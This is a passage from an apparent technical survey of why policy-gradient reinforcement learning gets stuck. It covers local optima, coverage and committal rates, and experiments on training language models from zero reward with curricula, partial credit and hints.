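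Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, describe a similar valley in a task with two places, left and right. The reward is −1 for each step spent staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and −2 for each move between them. If the discount factor exceeds one half, the best policy goes right and stays there. But if the policy must go right with the same probability in both places, always going left is a local optimum, because a small probability of going right mostly makes the agent move there and back, with a reward of −2 each way. At $\gamma=0.9$, this is true wherever the agent starts.

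Bhandari and Russo trace the problem to *policy improvement*, a step that picks the best action in each situation, assuming the old policy takes over afterwards. Policy improvement turns "always left" into "stay where you are", which needs different actions in the two places. The restricted policy class cannot represent this policy, although it can represent the best one. In tasks with finitely many situations and actions, bad local optima of this kind disappear if the parameters can express the policy that each improvement step produces.

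Shared parameters can trap even a learner that makes only one choice. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies policies that compute their preference for each action from shared features. In one example with three actions, some parameter settings bring the probability of the best action arbitrarily close to 1. But the features are chosen so that raising the preference for the second-best action relative to the worst also lowers the preference for the best action relative to the worst. If the best action starts out unlikely enough and the second-best likely enough, policy gradient never converges to the best action with any constant step size.

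### A trap without a valley

The two-choice example changes if the second choice can depend on the first. Let $q$ be the probability that the first choice is 1, and let $c$ be the probability that another 1 follows it. To keep the example small, a first 0 always leads to a second 0. The return and its slopes are then

$$J=0.5\,(1-q)+q\,c,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=c-0.5,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial c}=q.$$

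As with the two genes in the first section, there is no longer a valley, because the policy can raise $c$ first and then $q$. But gradient ascent changes both at once. It lowers $q$ until $c$ exceeds 0.5, and the slope in $c$ shrinks as $q$ falls.

A short calculation gives how far $q$ falls. With exact gradients, very small steps and one softmax preference for each choice, the quantity

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{1}{1-q}-\frac{1}{2c(1-c)}$$

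stays constant throughout training. If $q$ starts at 0.5 and $c$ at 0.1, $q$ drops to about 7% by the time $c$ reaches 0.5, and then recovers. At a step size of 1, it is back at 0.5 after about 190 updates. If $c$ starts at 0.01 instead, $q$ drops to about $2\times10^{-21}$, and the recovery takes more than $10^{21}$ updates. The policy still reaches 11 in the limit, but in any training run of realistic length it settles on 00.

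The chain with penalties has the same structure. A policy could learn the last steps first while losing almost no reward, but it rarely reaches them.

### Failures with exact gradients

*Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* examined whether noisy gradients are the main reason policy gradient methods get stuck. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 5-by-5 grid and can walk down to a good reward in one corner or right to a worse one in another. The grid is small enough to compute the gradient exactly, yet about 25% of random policy initializations still led to the worse reward. Around this solution, the gradient was negligible and none of the sampled directions improved the return. On the straight line between the parameters of the two solutions, the return fell into a sharp valley.

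Sampling noise cannot explain these failures, but the dip in return along the line between the two solutions doesn't show that a valley caused them. The policy was a table with separate parameters for each square, so the mixing formula above gives another path between the solutions, along which the return rises steadily. The trap with $q$ and $c$ is the more likely cause, because an agent that has learned to go right gains from going down only if it has also learned how to continue from there.

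A bonus for randomness removed the failures. The bonus was proportional to the policy's *entropy*,

$$H=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

which is largest when all actions are equally likely. When the researchers added this bonus to the reward and gradually reduced it during training, the share of runs that ended at the worse reward fell to zero. With the bonus, many directions led upwards from the worse solution. Making the policy more random as well turned the valley on the line into a smooth path, which in some cases rose all the way.

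*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives another reason to use such a bonus. It proved that a fixed entropy bonus speeds up convergence from a rate of $1/t$ to an exponential rate when the policy is a table and the gradients are exact. However, the policy then converges to the optimum of the modified reward, so the bonus has to shrink for the policy to become optimal under the original reward. Bonuses for randomness may have failed in the language-model experiments of Qu and colleagues because random steps rarely produce a correct solution to a hard mathematics problem, whereas they reach a corner of a small grid fairly often.

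The results for simulated robots were mixed. The researchers trained Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ and tested them without randomness. For a hopping and a walking robot, the average final reward was 2 to 8 times higher with more random policies than with $\sigma=0.1$, and the best step size was ten times larger at $\sigma=1$ than at $\sigma=0.1$. One poor hopping policy looked like a local optimum without randomness, since the return curved downward in about 85% of the sampled directions. At $\sigma=1$, nearly all of this curvature was too small to detect, and the return rose steadily along a straight line from this policy to a much better one.

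Other pairs of policies had no such rising line between them. For HalfCheetah, the researchers found none, and policies with different amounts of randomness ended up with similar rewards. They ran each setting only five times. They also warn that sampling random directions can miss a way up if only a few of many thousands lead to one.

### When gradient ascent must reach the best policy

For policies stored in a table, there are proofs that gradient ascent reaches the optimum. They rest on an identity that Agarwal and colleagues use to compare a policy $\pi$ with the best policy $\pi^*$:

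$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $d^*(s)$ is the share of time that the best policy spends in situation $s$, and $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ under the current policy. If the current policy is worse than the best one, the left side is positive, so at least one advantage on the right must be positive. So in at least one situation that the best policy visits, changing only the current policy's action there would help.

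The policy gradient contains the same advantage, but weighted by how often the *current* policy visits that situation. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume *coverage*, meaning that training episodes have some chance of starting in every situation. Under this condition, exact gradient ascent on a softmax table converges to the best policy. The proof requires a step size of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, or about $10^{-7}$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

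How good the coverage is affects the speed. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that a training episode starts in situation $s$, and let $D$ be the largest value of $d^*(s)/\mu(s)$. For a method that adjusts the action probabilities directly, with $S$ situations and $A$ actions, Agarwal and colleagues guarantee a return within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after

$$\frac{64\,\gamma\,S\,A\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\epsilon^2}$$

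updates. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a situation where only one training episode in 10,000 starts, then $D$ is at least 1,000 and the bound is at least a million times higher than with perfect coverage. The bound is also very loose. For 25 squares, four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and perfect coverage, it gives about $6\times10^{17}$ updates to come within 0.1 of the optimum.

Bhandari and Russo give an example of what can happen without coverage. An agent always starts at the left end of a row of states. Each step gives a reward of -1 at the left end, -2 in the middle and 0 at the right end, so over a long enough time it is best to keep moving right. But always moving left is a local optimum. Adding a small chance of moving right at the first state only lowers the total reward, because the agent enters the middle and then turns back. The gradient for all the other states is zero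 because the agent never visits them.

The agent could change its actions in those unvisited states without lowering its return, and leaving the left end would then increase its return, but the gradient does not move the policy toward those changes. If some training episodes start in other states, the agent can first learn to move right near the right end, and then from states progressively farther left.

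Coverage also fixes the example with $q$ and $c$. If half of the training episodes begin just after a first 1, $c$ rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 200 updates, while $q$ is still about 3%. Qu and colleagues did something similar when they let a language model continue from the opening of a human-written solution.

Bhandari and Russo extended their analysis to policies that can only approximate improvement steps, as one would expect of a large neural network. If the approximation error is at most $\epsilon$, then wherever the gradient is zero, the policy's performance is within $\kappa\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. The factor $\kappa$ is at most one divided by the starting probability of the least likely situation. This bound is reassuring only if the starting distribution covers the situations that a good policy would reach. If a language model always starts from a question, its starting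 distribution covers practically none of the partial texts that a good solution would pass through.

Even with coverage, convergence in the limit is compatible with being stuck in practice. For a single choice between actions, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* bounds the remaining gap after $t$ updates by

$$\frac{1}{p_{\min}^2\,t},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If $p_{\min}$ is one in a million and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound gives no information for the first $10^{12}$ updates.

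Small differences in the starting policy can greatly affect learning. In one example from the same paper, three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% quickly learns to pick the best action. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the gradient at first favours the second-best action, as in the example of coverage collapse in the previous section. $p_{\min}$ can also be exponentially small in the number of situations in a task, as Mei, Dai and colleagues note in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021).

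### Locking in a worse action by chance

These theorems assume exact gradients. A policy that learns from its own samples can also get stuck through bad luck, because an early update changes which actions it samples later.

The *natural policy gradient* is a variant that makes up for the weak push that rare actions normally get. For a single choice with exact gradients, it adds $\eta\,r(a)$ to the preference for each action $a$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and it reaches the best action exponentially fast. If the learner samples only one action per update, it instead adds

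$$\eta\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)}$$

to the preference for the sampled action, where $b$ is the baseline. The average update has the same effect as the exact one.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this method on two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Both rewards are above the baseline, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, which they call *committal* behaviour. The share of 100 runs that settled on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% across three increasing step sizes.

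A run locks in for good if the policy never samples the better action again. Suppose that the better action starts with a probability of one half, and that this probability halves every time the policy picks the worse action. The chance of picking the worse action forever is then

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots\approx0.29.$$

If the probability shrinks more slowly, as $\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac14,\dots$, the chance of missing the better action $T$ times in a row is $1/(T+1)$. This goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the policy is certain to sample the better action eventually.

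Mei and colleagues turned this difference into a general condition. They imagine that an algorithm samples the same action $a$ at every update, and ask how fast the probability of all other actions disappears. The *committal rate* is

$$\kappa(a)=\sup\left\{\alpha\ge0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)]<\infty\right\},$$

where $\pi_t(a)$ is the probability of $a$ after $t$ such updates. The rate is 1 if the other actions' probability shrinks as $1/t$, and infinite if it keeps halving. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best action only if $\kappa(a)\le1$ for every worse action $a$ that has a positive probability at the start.

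With positive rewards and no baseline, the ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of 1. The natural policy gradient has an infinite rate, which makes it much faster with exact gradients but gives it a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal action with sampled ones. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since an algorithm that never changes its policy meets it with a committal rate of 0 but never improves.

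Mei and colleagues proved a more general conflict between speed and certainty. Their result covers algorithms that commit equally fast to the best action and to at least one worse action, and for which sampling the best action never lowers its probability. If such an algorithm has a chance of converging faster than $1/t$, it is not certain to reach the best action. The proof assumes that each action always earns the same reward, so the risk comes from which actions the algorithm happens to sample, not from noisy rewards.

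TRPO and PPO build on the natural policy gradient, and Mei and colleagues see this as one reason the two algorithms' results vary so much between random seeds. They propose training several independent runs and keeping the best. If each run has a 22% chance of failing, the chance that three runs all fail is about 1%.

Reducing the variance of the gradient doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in. Chung and colleagues studied an example with three actions, whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0. The baseline that minimises the variance can lie below 0.7. When it does, sampling the second action makes that action more likely, so the policy may commit to it. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, the updates are noisier, but every sample moves the policy towards the best action, and the policy converges to it with probability 1. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the best two actions earn.

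Baselines had a similar effect in a task with many steps. Chung and colleagues trained agents in a 10-by-10 grid with four rooms, where two nearby rooms held rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 and the furthest held a reward of 1. They compared baselines equally far above and below the one that minimizes the variance of the updates, so that the updates were equally noisy in both cases. With the lower baselines, the policies lost their randomness sooner and tended to earn less. With the lowest, the agent got stuck on a policy that didn't reach any reward within the time limit. The higher baselines gave better returns, but the policies did not fully converge to the best route.

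GRPO avoids the simplest form of lock-in because its reward-driven update is zero when a model gives the same answer every time, which makes its committal rate 0. But an algorithm that never learns also has a committal rate of 0, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that GRPO will find a better answer in a reasonable time.

A more direct remedy is to collect samples with one policy and train another. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, provided that the update corrects for the difference between the two policies and the sampling policy gives every action a probability of at least $\varepsilon_t$ at update $t$, where $t\,\varepsilon_t^2$ grows without limit. This minimum probability may shrink over time, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$. The condition is easy to meet with three actions, but a language model has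 so many possible answers that no sampling rule can give each of them a useful probability. The answers that training can compare therefore depend heavily on the base model.

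## Training experiments on language models that start from zero reward

GRPO compares the scores of a model's answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if every answer scores zero. Several research groups have trained language models on tasks where this happens at the start, to find out what allows learning to begin.

A language model that starts from zero reward is on a plateau. As long as rewards can't be negative, zero is the lowest possible return, so no route to a better policy can pass through a lower one. Valleys become possible once training also rewards something else, such as easier problems or partly correct answers, because the policy then has a positive return that could fall.

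### Methods that need a first success

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a search puzzle with adjustable difficulty. Several branches run out from a central node. The model reads a list of which nodes are connected and must write the path from the centre to a given node at the end of a branch. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, never solved it. Picking a branch at random and following it correctly would succeed about one time in ten, so the base model evidently could not follow a branch of that length to its end.

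The researchers tried four training methods. The first was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The second, VinePPO, gives credit to individual reasoning steps. The model finishes the answer several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and the difference between the two success rates is the step's advantage. The third, progress rewards, works similarly, but a different model, called the prover, finishes the answers. The fourth, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right, which should encourage variety.

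All four methods stayed at zero on the hard puzzle, even though the researchers trained the two step-by-step methods about five times longer than the others. On a small puzzle with three branches of three nodes, which the base model solved about 20% of the time, all four succeeded. The researchers had to write their own versions of several methods, but the success on the small puzzle makes a simple programming error unlikely.

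VinePPO failed for the same reason as GRPO. A step's advantage is the difference between the success rates of attempts continued from before and after it, so if no attempt succeeds from either point, the advantage is zero. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning gives failed answers a very large negative weight when failure is almost certain, and the model ended up repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model prevented this, but the success rate remained at zero.

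When Prakash and Buvanesh used progress rewards with two provers that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles, between 50% and 60% of the reasoning steps received some credit. The trained model still solved none of the puzzles, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model. A step that helps a prover may not help a model that doesn't know how to continue from it. Progress rewards can therefore provide a nonzero training signal without leading to a policy that solves the task.

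### Which easier problems help

Prakash and Buvanesh made the hard puzzle learnable by adding easier puzzles to the training data, in equal proportions, without changing the algorithm. Not every kind of easier puzzle worked.

| Added puzzles | Hard puzzle | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Learned | Solves about 85% of the hard puzzles |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | Not learned | Often checks only two branches before answering |
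| 5 branches of 2 nodes | Not learned | Looks up the answer in the list and never backtracks |
| All three kinds | Learned | Solves every kind in the mixture |

In the two failed mixtures, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. The researchers attribute this to the model learning a habit on two-branch puzzles that doesn't work on ten-branch ones. That explanation is probably incomplete, because a model that accurately checked two of ten branches would still succeed about 20% of the time, which would give GRPO plenty to learn from.

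A model trained only on puzzles with five branches of five nodes could solve about 65% of the hard ones. It had crossed the hard puzzle's plateau without receiving any reward for a hard puzzle, because training on the easier puzzles had changed the parameters that both tasks use. The designer helped by choosing the easier puzzles, and the model found all the solutions itself.

It is less clear why two of the mixtures failed. Checking every branch also solves a puzzle with two branches, so learning to do so has no obvious reason to lower the reward. That suggests another plateau, but nobody has measured the return of policies between the two habits. Adding the five-by-five puzzles to both unhelpful sets made the hard task learnable, so a designer who has many kinds of easier problems may not need to know in advance which kind will help.

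Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a similar difference with programming tasks based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game. Each program receives a strip of coloured marks and must accept or reject it. The program can remove a mark from the front and choose its next step by that mark's colour, or add a mark to the end. The researchers invented a written notation for these programs, so no model could have been trained on it beforehand. The target problems were to write programs that accept strips containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, produced no correct program in 128 attempts per problem.

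The researchers trained the model on three basic kinds of *Manufactoria* problem, then on one of two intermediate kinds, and finally on the target problems. The intermediate problems involved either matching colour patterns or reading the colours as binary digits and checking whether the resulting number was large enough. Both kinds were about equally difficult, but only the pattern-matching problems led to near-complete mastery of the target. An easier problem evidently has to exercise the right skill to help, and the designer may not know which skill that is.

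### Partial credit and a sudden rise

Programming tasks offer another way to earn some reward before solving the whole problem, because a program that fails some tests may pass others. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test, GRPO made no progress on the target problems. When they instead rewarded the fraction of tests passed, the reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 updates. At that point, fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.

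The model learned the task when the researchers used partial credit only as a warm-up and then went back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 updates after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Each update used 16 programs for each of 48 problems, or 768 programs. At a success rate of 0.01%, a fully correct program would appear about once every 13 updates. The warm-up had therefore barely taught the model to solve the problems, but it had made successes just common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work.

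Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise *grokking*. The word originally described supervised networks that fit their training examples early, then much later suddenly did well on new ones. In this experiment, however, performance on the training problems stayed near zero until the rise.

They interpret the rise as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. But the same curve could appear if the model already used the strategy rarely and training steadily made it more common. For a single softmax choice with exact gradients, the success rate $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, so a policy that improves from 0.01% to 50% spends about 99% of its updates below 1%. The share is still about 90% with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, when groups are very large. Comparing the rare early successes with the later ones would show whether the strategy was new.

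The long wait under the all-or-nothing reward was a plateau, but the partial-credit stage may have contained a valley. For example, a program that accepts every strip passes all the tests where accepting is correct, and the first changes towards a real solution might fail some of those tests. Returning to the all-or-nothing reward would remove such a valley, because a program that fails one test then gets no more reward than one that fails them all. However, progress under partial credit may instead have levelled off because the reward landscape was flat there. The learning curves don't show which explanation is correct. The learner wrote all the programs, but in either case the designer gave it a starting point by writing the tests and choosing when to switch rewards.

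Saving correct programs and reusing them in later updates made the rise come earlier, but the model took longer to reach its final success rate. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the rise come earlier, but it made training less stable.

Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, showed the same long wait and sudden rise on the same target problems. So did Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the pattern-matching problems, although its performance collapsed when training continued after it had mastered them. The warm-up failed on a harder *Manufactoria* task, where partial credit rose slightly and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. The published settings list a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the length of the wait would vary between runs.

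To test how far such learning transfers, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The base model could already solve some of these problems, so they used only the all-or-nothing reward. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near update 200. On new problems of the same difficulty, the model solved 70% to 85%. It solved 50% to 75% of problems one level harder, 15% to 50% at the next level, and less than 10% at the hardest level.

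After crossing the plateau on one set of problems, the model also solved 60% to 70% of some problems that combined skills it had practised separately, where the base model had solved almost none. It still failed nearly all problems that needed a new kind of solution, such as those about balls whose paths repeat exactly.

### Close and distant levels of difficulty

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of why mixing easy and hard problems sometimes produces steady progress and sometimes long plateaus. It studies a small transformer that receives a starting state and a list of $L$ operations, writes the state after each operation, and gets a reward if the last state is correct. The transformer can already apply a single operation, but it has to learn *attention*, which here means picking the right operation from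 the list at each step.

Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. Once the model strongly prefers the correct operation to the others in the list, the success rate on problems of length $L$ is approximately $\Delta^L$, apart from lucky guesses, and the slope is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

The factor $\Delta^L$ makes the reward nearly flat on long problems while the model is unreliable. At $\Delta=0.5$, the expression is about 0.016 for 5 steps and $10^{-14}$ for 45. The factor $1-\Delta$ makes the slope shrink again once the model reliably solves problems of a given length. Supervised training avoids the initial flatness because it shows the model the correct state after every step.

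When training mixes short and long problems, practice on the short ones also helps with the long ones, because both need the same attention rule. But a longer list contains more wrong operations, so the same parameters give a lower $\Delta$. How quickly the model progresses depends on how much slope the short problems still provide when the longer ones start to produce rewards.

Suppose each length is $R$ times the one before. Let $d$ be the number of possible states and $C$ a constant that depends on how strongly the pretrained part of the network responds to attention. By the time the next length produces noticeable rewards, the model's attention to the correct operation on the shorter problems has reached roughly

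$$a=\frac{R}{C+R}.$$

The wait between mastering one length and seeing rewards on the next is then at most of order $d^{\,aC-1}$, times factors that don't depend on $R$. As the gaps between lengths grow, $a$ approaches 1, so with $d=100$ and $C=5$ the expression rises from about 56 at $R=3$ toward $10^8$. The theorems ignore constants and apply to very large $d$, so these numbers only illustrate how strongly the spacing matters.

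Closely spaced lengths therefore produce what Huang and colleagues call a *relay*, in which each length becomes learnable while the previous one still provides a strong signal. With wide gaps, the model appears to have finished the short problems and makes no visible progress on the long ones, but its attention is still improving because a tiny slope remains on the short problems. Once the longer problems produce noticeable rewards, the model masters them quickly, so the learning curve shows a long plateau followed by a jump.

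In this theory, problems of every length push attention in the same direction, so there is no valley, unlike in the tasks that Schaul and colleagues analysed, which pulled a shared parameter in opposite directions. The theory also assumes exact gradients, operations whose order matters, and very few shortcuts to the right final state. Its hard and easy problems differ only in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems may instead need rare knowledge or a search for the right method.

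They first tested the theory on a small network with 96 states. For convenience, they used operations whose order doesn't matter, contrary to the theorems' assumptions. When the network trained on a single length, it learned problems with 5 steps but not those with 15 or 45. When it trained on all three lengths together, learning spread from the shorter problems to the longer ones. When it trained only on lengths 5 and 35, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero for the whole run.

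They then trained two language models to multiply whole numbers. When trained on numbers of a single length, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached over 90% accuracy with three or four digits within 100 updates, but made no progress with five digits in 1,000 updates. When trained on a mix of every length from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths one after another and had some success even with nine digits. When the mix included only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero.

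Qwen3-4B-Base showed a similar difference between a mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits and one of 4, 10 and 18 digits. That comparison is weaker because the second mixture's top level is also much harder. The experiments support the prediction that wide gaps cause long plateaus. But the hardest lengths in the widely spaced mixtures never showed the predicted jump, and it is unknown whether more training would have produced it. The designer chose the range of lengths, but the order of learning emerged without a schedule.

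### When correct answers don't lead to learning

A model may fail to learn a problem even after a few early successes. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct answer during training but still solved the problem less than 10% of the time at the end. They trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if the result was the same in all three runs, so the rows below don't add up to 100%.

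| Model | No correct answer during training | Learned | Unlearnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |

One possible explanation is that correct answers to these problems were too rare. The researchers therefore gave every problem one correct and seven incorrect answers per update, reusing earlier correct answers when necessary. The learnable problems improved more slowly than before, but the unlearnable ones still lagged behind. Using groups of 64 answers on the unlearnable problems alone did not close the gap, nor did supervised training on correct solutions from another model. The failure of supervised training suggests that finding correct answers was not the only difficulty.

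The restrictions that GRPO places on each update didn't explain the gap either. Correct answers to the unlearnable problems were about as probable under the initial model as correct answers to the others, and clipping affected all groups similarly. Allowing larger updates or removing the penalty for drifting from the base model made no difference.

The unlearnable problems did have distinctive gradients. For each problem, Chen and colleagues computed the parameter change that would make the model's correct answers more likely, then compared the directions of these changes across problems. The directions were similar among easy problems, but those for unlearnable problems had little in common with the directions for other problems or with one another. Training on the rest of the data therefore helped little with the unlearnable problems, whereas in the graph puzzle, training on one version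 greatly improved performance on another.

Many of the correct answers also came from bad reasoning. In one example, the model found the right volume of a three-dimensional region, 32, by calculating the area of a square with corners outside the region. The reward makes such reasoning more likely, although the reasoning will rarely work on other problems. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers, it gave lower scores for unlearnable problems than for learnable ones, and the gap widened during training.

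The model received different rewards for different answers to these problems, so it was not on a perfectly flat plateau. A plausible explanation is that several lucky routes to the answer, which the model found by itself, push the parameters in inconsistent directions and leave little slope towards a method that works reliably. Nothing suggests that the model had to lose reward before it could improve, so the results don't indicate a valley.

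Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to write similar problems and simpler sub-problems. The model learned the sub-problems easily but hardly improved at the original problems. Further pretraining on 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning brought the gradients of hard problems closer to those of other problems, but the researchers did not test whether this made unlearnable problems learnable. Whether a problem counts as unlearnable also depends on when training stops. In longer runs, success on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while performance on separate test problems fell, which suggests memorisation.

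### Footholds for hard mathematics problems

A model can fail a problem every time because the problem itself is defective. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) started with 8,922 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 64 times each, and kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the reference answer. Many of the rejected problems were incomplete, referred to missing figures or had wrong reference answers, although some may have been too hard for GPT-5.4.

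A model can also fail because its answers are too long for the token limit. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *MagicBeanStalk* that gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, failed all eight attempts on 33.1% of a selection of harder problems when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and on 10.6% when the limit was 64,000. The token limit was therefore the obstacle for many of the problems it failed at 16,000 tokens.

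For problems that are valid but too hard, a designer can supply part of the solution. Qu and colleagues gave the learner the opening of a human-written solution and had it find the rest. *Cog-DRIFT* later tested a version in which the model writes its own partial solutions as hints. After training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 6.5% of the hard problems without hints, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 1.0%.

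The paper's own method presents each question first with four possible answers, then with ten, then with part of the answer filled in, and finally in its original form. A question moves to the next form when the model gets at least half of its attempts right. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 10.1% on the original questions and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 8.6%.

Plain GRPO on the original questions reached 6.4% with Qwen, compared with 0% with Llama. One reason may be that a model with a 1% success rate would still fail 64 times in a row about half the time. Qwen could therefore start learning without reformulation, although reformulation improved its results.

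The designer needs the correct answer to write the options, but not a worked solution. The weakness of multiple-choice questions is that the model can guess. With four options, it initially chose correctly 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If it guessed at random whenever it could not work out the answer, about two thirds of its correct answers were guesses. Later forms of the question make guessing harder, and training on several forms seems to be important. In a separate supervised experiment, training on both four-option and partly filled-in questions raised performance on a different set of hard problems from 15.7% to 18.4%, while training on either form alone hardly changed it.

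Guo and colleagues use the model's own failed attempts to find correct answers. Their method, LatentRevise, takes the first 80% of a failed attempt and adjusts the numerical representations of its tokens, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. The adjustments make the known correct answer more likely and the original failed ending less likely. Each adjusted representation must remain a mixture of real token representations, which prevents the adjustments from encoding the answer in arbitrary numbers. The model then writes a new ending, and the method keeps the result if the final answer is correct.

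This produced at least one correct answer for about 40% of the problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had always failed. Training on these problems with the revised answers raised the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts from 46.7% to 53.5%, averaged over four benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO on the same problems lowered it to 44.8%. Without the signal from the correct answer, the method reached 39.6%.

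The learner wrote the original reasoning and the new ending, but the designer's answer key determined the direction of the revision. The check covers only the final answer, so some revised solutions may contain the same kind of faulty reasoning that Chen and colleagues found in unlearnable problems.

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu and colleagues supplied much more help. They took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b always failed and obtained correct solutions from five stronger models. For each problem, they wrote a simpler sub-problem that used some of the same reasoning, and put it in the prompt along with its solution. They checked that this example did not reveal the solution to the original problem. The model then solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%.

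This experiment didn't change the model's parameters. It shows that the existing model could solve many of these problems when given the right example, so it had often failed because it didn't know which approach to use. It doesn't show that training can make the model find that approach without help, or what the return landscape looks like during that training.

To create training data, Lu and colleagues had stronger models split hard problems into simpler ones, write harder variations of the simplest parts, and combine these into new problems. They kept only problems that gpt-oss-120b solved in some but not all of eight attempts. This method produced usable training problems from 74.7% of about 1,250 hard originals, compared with 43.8% when the stronger models wrote variations of the originals directly.

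After training on the new problems, the model solved 25.0% of the hard originals at least once in eight attempts. The untrained model solved 9.5% on a fresh set of attempts, so some of its earlier failures were due to chance. Training on the simple variations gave 23.2%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points, or about one standard error. Splitting and recombining problems had a clearer advantage on eight mathematics benchmarks, with an average accuracy of 69.8%, compared with 66.8% for the simple variations and 61.2% before training. It also produced more usable training problems, but the evidence that it helped the model solve more of the original problems than the simple variations did is weak.

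## Comparisons of reasoning models with the models they started from

Lu and colleagues showed, by putting worked examples in the prompt, that a model can have an ability that its usual answers don't reveal. Researchers test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out existing ones by comparing a trained model with its base model, usually giving both many attempts at each problem.

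The comparison also helps show how far training moves through the return landscape. Policy gradients could reinforce the final behaviour from the start if the base model already produced it occasionally. If the base model almost never did, training must have crossed regions of flat or lower return to reach it.

### What many attempts can show

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers per problem, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

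$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If each attempt at a problem has a probability $p$ of success, a model given 256 independent attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once when $p=1\%$, a 23% chance when $p=0.1\%$ and a 2.5% chance when $p=0.01\%$.

A trained model can do better than its base model at $k=1$ and worse at large $k$. Suppose that a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and that after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Training has raised average accuracy from 5% to 45%. But the base model scores higher with 14 or more attempts per problem, and with 256 attempts it scores almost 100%, compared with 61% for the trained model.

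If the base model does well at large $k$, it can already produce the correct answers, but a training run might still not sample them. A run that samples eight answers per question and goes through its questions ten times generates 80 answers to each. If each answer has a probability $p=0.1\%$ of being correct, there is only an 8% chance that any of the 80 is correct, although 1,024 attempts would probably include a correct one.

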